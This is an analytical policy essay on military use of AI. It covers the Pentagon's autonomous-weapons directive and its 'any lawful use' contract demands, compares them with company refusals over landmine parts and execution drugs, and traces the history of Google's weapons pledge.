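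The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but the 2023 directive still seemed to be the latest public version in early December. An update is not suspicious in itself, because ten years passed between the first version and the second, and AI has changed a great deal since 2023. Just Security favours updating the directive's definitions but not overhauling it. Suppliers have to decide now whether to rely on safeguards that the Pentagon has been ordered to rewrite.

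### The demand for "any lawful use"

Hegseth issued his order on contracts on 9 January, five months before Trump's memorandum, in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that models do not reliably do what people intend. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused the clause, while OpenAI and several other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms.

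The clause allows more than the directive does, because the directive is policy and not law. A commander who fielded an autonomous weapon without the senior review would breach the directive. But if the weapon complied with the law of war and no statute forbade it, the use would probably still be lawful. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore agrees to uses that current Pentagon policy forbids, as well as any that a future policy allows.

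Two other instructions in Hegseth's memorandum could affect weapons. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. The directive's testing rules are not statutory, but he did not mention the directive, and it has its own waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the board could waive those rules. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time for the tests and approvals the directive requires when a weapon's algorithms change.

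There is a sensible case for the clause. A commander cannot easily run an operation when each software supplier sets its own rules, and may not remember in an emergency which supplier forbids what. Military lawyers are also better placed than a software company to apply the law of war to a particular strike.

Trump's memorandum extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. These agencies must use "contractual clauses or other means" to keep companies from interfering with deployed systems. The order to end contracts also covers subcontracting work. An agency head who grants a waiver must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that the waiver provision leaves room for the National Security Agency to keep using Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

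Read strictly, the memorandum's rule concerns a company's *ability* to interfere, so it might still allow a usage policy that the company has no technical means to enforce. Hegseth's clause closes that gap by removing the policy itself. Both documents are instructions to officials and bind suppliers only through contracts. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Trump's memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

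### What Congress has done

Until this year Congress mainly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and the act for fiscal 2025 added an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members of Congress may therefore know more about waivers and reviews than the public does.

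In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would write the directive's senior review into statute, so that a later administration could not abolish it alone. It would also spell out what human judgment requires in practice:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack.
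- The weapon must have a fail-safe that returns it to manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would create a database of failures and near misses and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban autonomous weapons. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Much of the text comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. Other Democrats had introduced their own bills, including Kirsten Gillibrand, who also wanted to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. The committee did not adopt that ban.

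The House version is looser. It instructs the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to officials. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text. The Senate's provisions have some bipartisan support, but Liang describes their path to final passage as uncertain.

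### British and Chinese policy

Britain's published position resembles the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand.

China has supported a prohibition in principle but has defined the banned weapons narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the Group of Governmental Experts distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own functions. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A weapon that searches only for trucks and stops after 20 minutes would lack several of these features.

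Neither policy would therefore give a developer a firm rule to rely on in place of its own.

### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an American military operator picks out a supply truck on a screen and launches a small attack drone at it. Jamming cuts the drone's radio link halfway to the truck. The drone's software then searches the area and finds a different truck that fits its target profile, and the drone destroys it.

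The war in Ukraine has produced similar cases. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said AI identified the targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to machines of this kind.

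The law does not forbid the American drone itself, but the commander who orders the launch has to judge whether it can tell a military truck from a civilian one, and what else might be in the area. The attack may be lawful on an empty road behind the front, but probably is not near a town. If the software looked for people instead of trucks, the drone would fall under the ban that the ICRC called for again in December in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

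Under the directive, the drone would be a semi-autonomous weapon, exempt from the senior review, if it only flew on to the truck its operator chose. Because it is meant to find a new truck when the link fails, it has an autonomous mode and needs both approvals. The officials could grant them if the drone performed well in tests and stayed within the area and time its commander intended.

If units needed thousands of autonomous drones within weeks during a war, one senior official could request a waiver and the deputy secretary could grant it. The services would still have to meet the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment, but the three officials would no longer have to check that they had.

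A limit set by the developer would still apply after an approval or a waiver. If a contract said that a person must approve each target, a jammed drone could continue to the truck its operator chose, but it could not pick another target. Some drones would crash or turn back without hitting anything, and an enemy might jam more often as a result. A rule that made every jammed drone abort would be a greater military disadvantage.

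The limit would also apply to fewer cases than it seems to. A drone that has lost its link cannot use a large model on a distant server, so the software that picks the second truck would have to run on the drone. That software would more likely be a small image-recognition program from a defence company than a model such as Claude or ChatGPT. A frontier developer's limit would matter mainly if the Pentagon put a compact version of the developer's model on the drone, or used the large model beforehand to write the targeting code. A contract that mentions only "use in autonomous weapons" may not cover writing that code.

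The Senate draft might achieve more. An operator cannot supervise, stop or retake manual control of a drone without a radio link, so the draft's requirements could rule out the search for a second truck, whoever supplied the software. Pentagon lawyers might argue that the drone allows supervision whenever the link works. Congress would need to settle that point in the text.

### Do existing rules make company limits unnecessary?

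On paper, the Pentagon's safeguards are substantial. They cover the whole life of a weapon, and the people who apply them know more about combat than an AI company does. The Pentagon can also test a model on classified data and in realistic exercises, which a developer usually cannot. A company that assumed the armed forces would use its model recklessly would therefore be treating them unfairly.

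But the argument depends on the safeguards holding, and the Pentagon has given suppliers reasons to doubt them. It is under orders to rewrite the directive, and it does not disclose its reviews. Liang reports that its latest budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. Officials tell suppliers to trust these safeguards, but the clause they ask suppliers to sign would stay in force even if the safeguards were removed.

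The Pentagon could address this by writing the directive into its contracts. A supplier would permit use in autonomous weapons only under the January 2023 text, without the waiver, even if officials later changed the directive. This term would go beyond the law but not beyond the government's published policy, so nobody could fairly accuse the company of inventing rules for the armed forces. It would not satisfy a developer that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets, because the 2023 text would let officials approve the jammed drone.

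If Congress enacted the Senate draft, its requirements would become law, and a use would have to meet them to fall under "any lawful use." A supplier could then sign the clause knowing that no Secretary could remove the senior review by memorandum. Until that happens, suppliers who accept that existing rules suffice are relying on the restraint of the officials who can change those rules.

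## Companies that refused to supply landmine parts and execution drugs

A supplier that does not want to rely on officials' restraint can refuse to sell for uses it objects to. Companies have done this with lethal uses that were legal. In the 1990s American electronics and munitions firms renounced the trade in parts for antipersonnel landmines, and from 2011 drugmakers tried to stop their products from being used in executions. These cases help show whether such a refusal is an ordinary business choice. They also help test the more ambitious claim that private refusals help create norms, which are shared expectations that people follow even where no law requires it.

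### The 1996 rules on landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Human Rights Watch estimated that mines killed or injured more than 26,000 people a year in the mid-1990s, almost all of them civilians. States tried to deal with the problem in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By May 1996 more than 40 of them supported a total ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* by Maslen and Herby (1998), who both took part in the later treaty negotiations for the International Committee of the Red Cross. But the CCW makes decisions by consensus, which the ban's supporters could not get.

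The parties instead tightened the CCW's existing protocol on mines. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the new rules regulate mines without banning them. Armed forces may use only mines that ordinary equipment can detect, and must either keep them inside marked and protected minefields or use types that destroy and deactivate themselves after a time.

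This suited the United States. In the same month, President Bill Clinton promised to lead a global effort against antipersonnel mines but kept the right to produce "smart" ones, which blow themselves up after a set period, usually between four and 48 hours. An American company could therefore legally keep supplying the Pentagon with mine parts.

### The campaign against the makers of mine parts

Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) named 47 companies that had helped to make American antipersonnel mines, their components or the systems that scatter them. The organisation found many of the names on invoices made public in a lawsuit over the Accudyne mine factory in Wisconsin. No company made a whole mine. The Pentagon usually hired one large contractor, which bought parts from many others.

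Human Rights Watch wrote to all 47 companies and asked them to renounce any future involvement in landmine production. Seventeen agreed, 17 declined in writing, and 13 sent no written answer.

Motorola was the first company to agree to try to keep its parts out of antipersonnel mines. A film shot in 1995 showed a Khmer Rouge guerrilla in Cambodia opening a Chinese mine with a Motorola chip inside. The company began to investigate its exports, and in May 1996 Human Rights Watch told it that two American mine systems also contained its parts. After an internal audit confirmed this, Motorola promised in July to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling any part intended for an antipersonnel mine. It sent its subsidiaries a 40-page manual on how to apply the policy. Several smaller firms then adopted Motorola's wording almost unchanged.

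The promise covered only sales the company knew about, so a distributor could still pass its chips on to a mine factory. Plastic Products, a Minnesota firm, took a step that was easier to check. It told Accudyne it would stop moulding mine parts and arranged to return the tools.

The companies that declined to renounce the mine trade gave reasons that people still give in the dispute over AI. CAPCO, a Colorado contractor, said it would support the need for self-destructing mines "as deemed necessary by our Government". Quantic Industries considered these political decisions and wished the campaigners success with public officials. Vishay, which made basic electronic components, said it often knew neither the final customer nor the purpose. Alliant Techsystems, which had won $336 million in antipersonnel and antitank mine contracts between 1985 and 1995, denied that companies like it had contributed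 to the world's landmine problem. Its denial left out decades of mine exports by American firms, but the distinction between old mines and self-destructing ones was serious. Even Compensated Devices, which renounced the trade, thought that campaigners should stop the long-lived mines first and argue about the self-destructing ones later.

The pledges had almost no immediate effect on supply. The Pentagon's last contracts for antipersonnel mines ended in late 1996, and it had no plans to buy more through fiscal 2004. Human Rights Watch believed that nobody in the United States had made the mines since November 1996. Mines also did not appear to bring any of the 17 companies a significant share of its income.

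Even so, 30 companies would not make the promise. AAI, a Maryland contractor, told Human Rights Watch that it did not intend to make mine parts, but asked not to be listed among the companies that had renounced them. A firm that hopes to sell other things to the Pentagon may not want a reputation for refusing. But Hughes Aircraft and Olin Ordnance, also military suppliers, did renounce antipersonnel mines, so a defence contractor could reject one lawful weapon without leaving the defence business.

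Journalists, as well as campaigners, changed companies' minds. Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker in which the Norwegian government held a majority stake, at first reserved the right to supply mine parts in "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances. Norwegian journalists then asked their government whether it would let an American subsidiary avoid Norway's ban on mine production. Dyno Nobel renounced the business within days.

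### A treaty made outside the CCW

In October 1996, Canada hosted a meeting of states that favoured a ban on landmines. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria drafted the text, and governments discussed it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels.

The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997 under different rules from the CCW's. Only states that had endorsed the aim of a comprehensive ban could vote, and if they failed to reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for antitank systems that include antipersonnel mines, but the other delegations refused both.

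In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which took effect in March 1999, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Its members may not use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

Maslen and Herby credit the success to political will, the campaigners, the South African chairman of the Oslo conference and the media attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. They do not mention the companies. The timing also suggests the companies had a minor role, because more than 40 governments already supported a ban when Motorola made its pledge.

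For many years, the United States behaved almost as if it had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, it produced no new antipersonnel mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The companies' pledges may have helped a little, because the Pentagon would have had to look harder for parts if it had wanted new mines, but government policy explains more. Human Rights Watch later traced one Pentagon purchase of purely antitank systems partly to a planned moratorium on using antipersonnel mines. The moratorium was due to start in 1999, but the government cancelled it.

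### Five European withdrawals

At the start of 2025, every member of the European Union belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during the war, but the other members say the treaty does not allow this.

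In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, the Polish politician Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska argues that any war would bring mines to Polish soil anyway, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines, and Finland intends to acquire a million, according to *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026). Hegseth loosened American policy in December 2025 so that commanders can decide where to use self-deactivating mines. Landmines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

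The withdrawals are a reason to expect less from a company's pledge. Most of the world's governments had written the ban on mines into law, and members had destroyed more than 55 million mines under it, but the members that felt most threatened left within a year. Some 160 states remain, so the norm has not collapsed, but a single company's promise has far less support than a treaty. Electronics firms in Finland and Poland may soon face a harder version of Motorola's choice, because their own governments now want the mines and will be placing orders.

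### Three drugmakers and lethal injection

Hospira was the only American maker of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic. All but one of the 35 states that executed prisoners by lethal injection used it, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). Hospira planned to move production from North Carolina to Italy. The Italian authorities demanded proof that no prison would ever use the drug in an execution, the Associated Press (2011) reported. Hospira sold mainly to wholesalers and concluded that it could not guarantee this, so it stopped making the drug in January 2011.

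Hospira had often said that it disapproved of the use of its drug in executions, and the London campaign group Reprieve had pressed it to act, but it stopped making the drug only when Italy imposed a condition that it could not meet. Germany's health minister was also urging drugmakers not to supply the United States, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011). European governments therefore bear much of the responsibility for Hospira's decision. The shortage that had delayed executions in California and Oklahoma the year before came from a problem with the supply of the active ingredient, not from moral objections, as the company explained in Live Science's *Company Ceases Manufacture of Death Penalty Drug*.

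The decision also harmed surgical patients, because Hospira had found no way to keep sodium thiopental from prisons without taking it from hospitals too. In AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage*, the American Society of Anesthesiologists says that doctors still considered the drug a first choice in many cases, including some operations on older patients and women giving birth.

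The Danish company Lundbeck made an injectable form of pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use against severe epileptic seizures. Several US states had switched to pentobarbital for executions. In July 2011 Lundbeck moved its sales to a specialty pharmacy that checked each order and turned away prisons in states that were carrying out lethal injections. Hospitals could still get the drug, but buyers had to promise in writing not to resell it without permission.

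Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, announced similar controls on seven drugs in May 2016. It would sell them only to selected buyers who agreed not to resell them to prisons for executions, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*. Dyer (2016), in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*, reported that all 25 makers with federal approval to sell potential execution drugs had now declared their opposition to this use. The earlier companies had cited moral or business reasons. Pfizer's announcement had little immediate effect because Hospira had prohibited this use of its products before Pfizer bought it, according to WHYY's *Pfizer says it’s blocking use of drugs for lethal injections*.

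### How the states kept executing prisoners

Prison officials looked for other sources. The Death Penalty Information Center, a research group that tracks American executions, describes the first responses in *Update on Lethal Injection*. Arizona and California sought suppliers abroad, and Nebraska bought sodium thiopental from India. Oklahoma and Ohio chose pentobarbital. After Lundbeck restricted its version, Texas and other states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and sell them without federal approval of the product.

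Campaigners then pressed the pharmacies too, and many states passed laws to keep suppliers' names secret. California officials put the cost of the drugs for one execution at about $4,193, but a 2014 email shows them trying to buy 200 grams of one drug for an initial $500,000. The deal required them to hide the seller's name. Some of the states' sources were illegal, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

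In January 2024 Alabama executed a prisoner with nitrogen, which kills by replacing the oxygen a person breathes. Nitrogen is a common industrial gas, so drugmakers don't control its supply.

The drug companies' refusals had real effects, unlike those of the mine companies. They delayed executions, raised the price of the drugs and pushed states towards less regulated suppliers. They did not end executions. American states executed 20 people in 2016, the year of Pfizer's announcement, and more than 40 in 2025. The refusals may also have caused prisoners to suffer, because officials replaced a familiar drug with drugs and methods they had hardly tried.

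### The complaint that drugmakers obstructed the voters' choice

In 2015, when the Supreme Court heard *Glossip v. Gross*, a case about Oklahoma's substitute drugs, Justice Samuel Alito spoke of a "guerrilla war" against the death penalty. He complained that opponents who could not persuade legislatures to abolish it were cutting off the drugs that made executions less painful. His complaint became stronger in November 2016, six months after Pfizer's announcement, when Nebraskans restored the death penalty their legislature had abolished and Californians voted against repealing theirs.

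Critics could fairly say that a few companies, some under pressure from European governments, made it harder to carry out a punishment that Americans had chosen. This objection is strongest against Hospira, because no other American company made the drug and because Italian officials had in effect influenced executions in Ohio.

When Nebraska's voters decided what their state could do to prisoners, they did not require Pfizer to help. A state can still carry out its law by finding a willing seller, making the drug itself or choosing another method, and the states did at least two of these. The democratic objection would be stronger if the companies had tried to stop the state from using every method of execution, or if a refusal had left it with none.

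A company has much less power to restrict how its product is used after the sale. In August 2018 Fresenius Kabi, a German drugmaker, asked a federal judge to stop a Nebraska execution because it believed the state had obtained the company's drugs in breach of its distribution rules. The judge refused, reasoning that a delay would effectively nullify Nebraska's law, and the state carried out the execution. Fresenius Kabi was entitled to refuse to sell to the prison, but it could not get a court to enforce that refusal once the prison had the drugs.

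### Do private refusals build norms?

The argument is that one company refuses in public, others copy it, supplying the product becomes disreputable, buyers begin to feel the stigma too, and governments eventually write the norm into law. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then the UN's human rights chief, took a similar view in 2016. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UN chief lauds Pfizer’s decision to ban use of its drugs* reports that he praised companies for furthering the trend towards ending the death penalty.

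Both cases support the first stage. Other firms copied the wording of Motorola's promise, and by 2016 no federally approved drugmaker was openly willing to supply drugs for executions.

The evidence for stigma is more mixed. General Electric would not discuss its past sales of mine components, which suggests embarrassment, but most of the firms that Human Rights Watch named would not renounce the trade. State prison systems responded to the drugmakers' refusals by hiding their suppliers. They evidently knew that sellers feared publicity, but did not change their own view of executions.

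Neither case is an example of company refusals leading to law. Governments moved against mines before the companies did, and no national ban on executions has followed the drugmakers' refusals. In both cases the companies applied a norm that already existed elsewhere. Motorola acted when dozens of governments wanted to ban mines. The drugmakers acted on Europe's rejection of the death penalty in the United States, which had not accepted it. They often did so because European officials, journalists or campaigners pushed them to.

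This role is more modest than founding a norm, but still useful. Refusals can spread a norm to places where the law does not yet require it, and they make a buyer explain why it wants something that its usual suppliers will not sell. An AI developer that refuses to let its model aim weapons at people would also be spreading an existing norm, because the ICRC and many governments already support that rule. The drugmakers' experience suggests that the developer should not expect its refusal to change the buyer's mind, and that the buyer may turn to less careful suppliers.

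### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Like AI models, these landmine parts and execution drugs had more than one use. Many of the mine parts that Human Rights Watch traced were ordinary resistors, diodes and chips of the kind also used in pagers and refrigerators. General Electric's subsidiaries sold plastic powder and synthetic rubber to an Italian firm that could make 1.6 million antipersonnel mines from them. Sodium thiopental, which was used in executions, was primarily a medicine.

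Sellers of mine parts and execution drugs could usually guess the purpose of an order from who placed it, as when the Accudyne plant ordered parts for mine bodies or a prison ordered an anaesthetic. Lundbeck could therefore stop most executions with its drug by turning away one type of customer. The Pentagon, by contrast, could use an AI model for many purposes, so a developer that refused its order would also block harmless uses, much as Hospira took its drug away from surgeons. A developer that wants to keep selling needs a rule about use, and like Motorola, it can enforce that rule only against uses it knows about.

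An AI developer also keeps changing its product. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what each new version of their models will refuse to do, and the Pentagon wants the newest version, so it depends on a supplier whose next delivery may behave differently. Motorola could not change a chip in a buried mine, and a drug company could not change a vial of pentobarbital after a prison had bought it. A government therefore has a better reason to distrust an AI developer that sets conditions than it had to distrust Motorola.

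The same dependence makes a refusal more effective over time. Nebraska's Indian supply of sodium thiopental was due to expire in 2012, so the state could not rely on one purchase for long. An AI model does not expire, but rivals overtake it within months, so an armed force that lost access to new versions would soon be using an inferior tool.

The mine campaigners could also point to tens of thousands of victims a year, many of them children, and show the public film of a company's own chip inside a mine. Autonomous weapons have killed far fewer people so far, and outsiders often cannot tell whether software chose a particular target, which makes it harder to shame a supplier or a buyer. Maslen and Herby concluded from the mine campaign that governments should regulate a new weapon without waiting for casualties on that scale, and they cited the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted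 in advance.

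## Google's 2018 weapons pledge and its withdrawal in 2025

Employee protests led Google to promise in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, whereas Motorola had given up landmine parts under pressure from outside campaigners. Google kept the promise on its website for almost seven years before removing it in 2025, which makes it a useful test of whether voluntary limits last.

### Project Maven and the employees' protest

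The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, supplied software that recognised objects in drone footage. Google said at the time that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. But the Pentagon analysed the footage to help choose targets, so employees had reason to doubt that the distinction mattered much.

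Several thousand Google employees signed an open letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and nearly a dozen resigned, according to The Intercept (2018). More than 700 academics asked Google to end its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon and never to develop military technology. In early June 2018, Google decided not to renew the contract.

### What Google ruled out and what it left open

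Within a week Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published a set of AI principles, which Google called "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. Google also listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. These included weapons and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

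Fortune (2018) called the pledge vague, and the weapons wording did leave much open. The principal purpose of a missile's guidance system is to cause injury, while a program that recognises vehicles in video has no such purpose, although an officer could use it to decide what to bomb. That use might "directly facilitate" injury, but Google did not explain how direct the link had to be, so it is unclear whether the principles would have ruled out Maven itself.

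Google also said that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Its later contracts went beyond these areas. In 2021 it took on Project Nimbus, a contract that gives Israel's military and arms makers access to AI tools (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's main cloud computing contract. Neither deal plainly broke the pledge, because a cloud service is not a weapon. Google had not appointed anyone outside the company to judge such cases, and had said that it might adapt its approach as it learned.

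DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was covered by stricter promises. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of the laboratory's technology. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

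### Maven without Google

AI News (2019) reported that Palantir, an American data analysis company, had taken over the Maven work. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, considers this too simple, because Amazon and Microsoft had also worked on Maven and public records leave their later roles unclear. The Pentagon did eventually certify Palantir as the only company able to supply the Maven Smart System, the project's main targeting software, arguing that competing systems would need dozens or hundreds of additional connections to military data.

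The protesters got Google out of Project Maven, but those who hoped to keep the technology out of war did not succeed. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every American combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System and that the military has used it in operations against Iran. Google's departure probably did not delay Maven for long, since other contractors were already involved.

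### The removal of the weapons language

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles. They dropped the list of applications that Google would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. Google attributed the change to global competition for leadership in AI, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Hassabis has also argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

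Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. It applied much the same test in 2018, but alongside a list of prohibited uses. The list ruled out some projects before anyone proposed them, whereas the test leaves the decision to whoever weighs the benefits at the time. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". That is roughly true of the test, but Google had deleted the prohibitions.

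The Pentagon did not force Google to withdraw the pledge. Hegseth did not demand "any lawful use" clauses until eleven months later. However, Trump had returned to office two weeks before Google's announcement, and the company may have expected pressure.

There is a reasonable case for the new policy. Russia invaded Ukraine after Google wrote the first version, and a company that comes to think its rule is wrong should be able to change it. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over its military work, replies in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google could accept both points and still restrict particular uses. This is a good reply because Google could have narrowed its prohibition, for example to allow missile defence, but deleted it instead.

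Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, criticised the reversal. Inside DeepMind, many employees expressed disappointment when Turner pointed out on an internal channel that Hassabis's two positions were inconsistent. Staff protested in much larger numbers in 2026, when Google signed a classified contract.

### Google's terms with the Pentagon in 2026

In July 2025, Google announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of this by August 2025, and the agreement runs until July 2027, according to the award record on HigherGov, a procurement database.

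That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gave its staff access to Gemini, Google's AI model. Daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Google lost its exclusive position in August, when ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, joined the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

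On 27 April 2026, Google amended its contract to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may use it for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use the technology for mass surveillance at home or in autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, and Google does not intend it for these purposes. But legal experts quoted in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) think this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Even if it were binding, it would add little to existing policy, because "appropriate" oversight is close to the Pentagon's own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

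Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, interprets this as an obligation to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. If he is right, Google can no longer rely on training its models to refuse such uses either.

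These terms come from press reports because the contract is not public. A lawsuit by The Intercept produced more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies, but as of September the government had not released Google's classified terms (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had given almost no contractual details of its May agreements with eight AI companies.

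Google maintains that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and it has turned down at least one weapons project since 2025. Its proposal was among those selected in a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, but it withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Turner accepts that this review has real power over some projects. He objects that it cannot assess uses Google never hears about, and a classified contract for any lawful purpose allows many of those.

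About 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal before Google agreed to it, and about 1,000 had signed by the following week. DeepMind's British staff moved to form a union (Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Turner resigned, as did a director working on Android security, who said management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October.

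Google kept the contract. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists on which people organised in 2018. Management could also argue, as it could not in 2018, that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused them.

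### Can a company keep a limit that it sets alone?

The durability argument is that a company can drop a limit as easily as it adopted it, so nobody should rely on one. Google's history supports this. Google could remove the weapons language without any outsider's consent, and no outsider could sue over it. Its 2014 promise to DeepMind should have been stronger than a public pledge because it was part of a sale agreement, but after the sale, the founders who might have enforced it worked for Google.

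Governments also abandon commitments, as the withdrawals from the landmine treaty showed. But Google only had to publish a new web page to drop its pledge, while a government leaving a treaty has to give notice and usually has to win a vote.

Defenders of voluntary limits can reply that nearly seven years of restraint still had effects. The evidence for this is better than the durability argument suggests:

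- In 2018 Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. Turner credits the principles, although Google also said that it lacked some of the required security certifications.
- In March 2026 some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. They feared that it might pull out again. Their doubts grew when Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.
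- Google left the drone competition a year after it removed the weapons language, so some of the caution of 2018 seems to have outlasted the text.

The pledge mostly affected Google itself, in the contracts it sought and how far the Pentagon trusted it. It is much harder to show that the pledge changed what the armed forces could do. Maven grew without Google, and for most of the period general-purpose models were too weak for much military use, so the pledge ruled out little that the Pentagon badly wanted from Google. Google dropped the pledge soon after the models became more useful to the military.

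The pledge's other benefit was that its wording was public, so anyone could see when Google removed it, and journalists and employees could ask why. By contrast, Google never announced the classified deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it from a Signal group at 11:45 at night.

### What would make a limit harder to drop

A company could put its limit in its charter, so that managers could not remove it without a shareholder vote. At Google's parent, Alphabet, this would give the decision to the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold a majority of the votes. Hassabis once sought a separate legal structure for DeepMind with a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis now prefers to rely on personal trust and a say in decisions, because he thinks a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Turner replies that an executive would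 face the same pressure with worse incentives, including shares in the company and friendships with colleagues.

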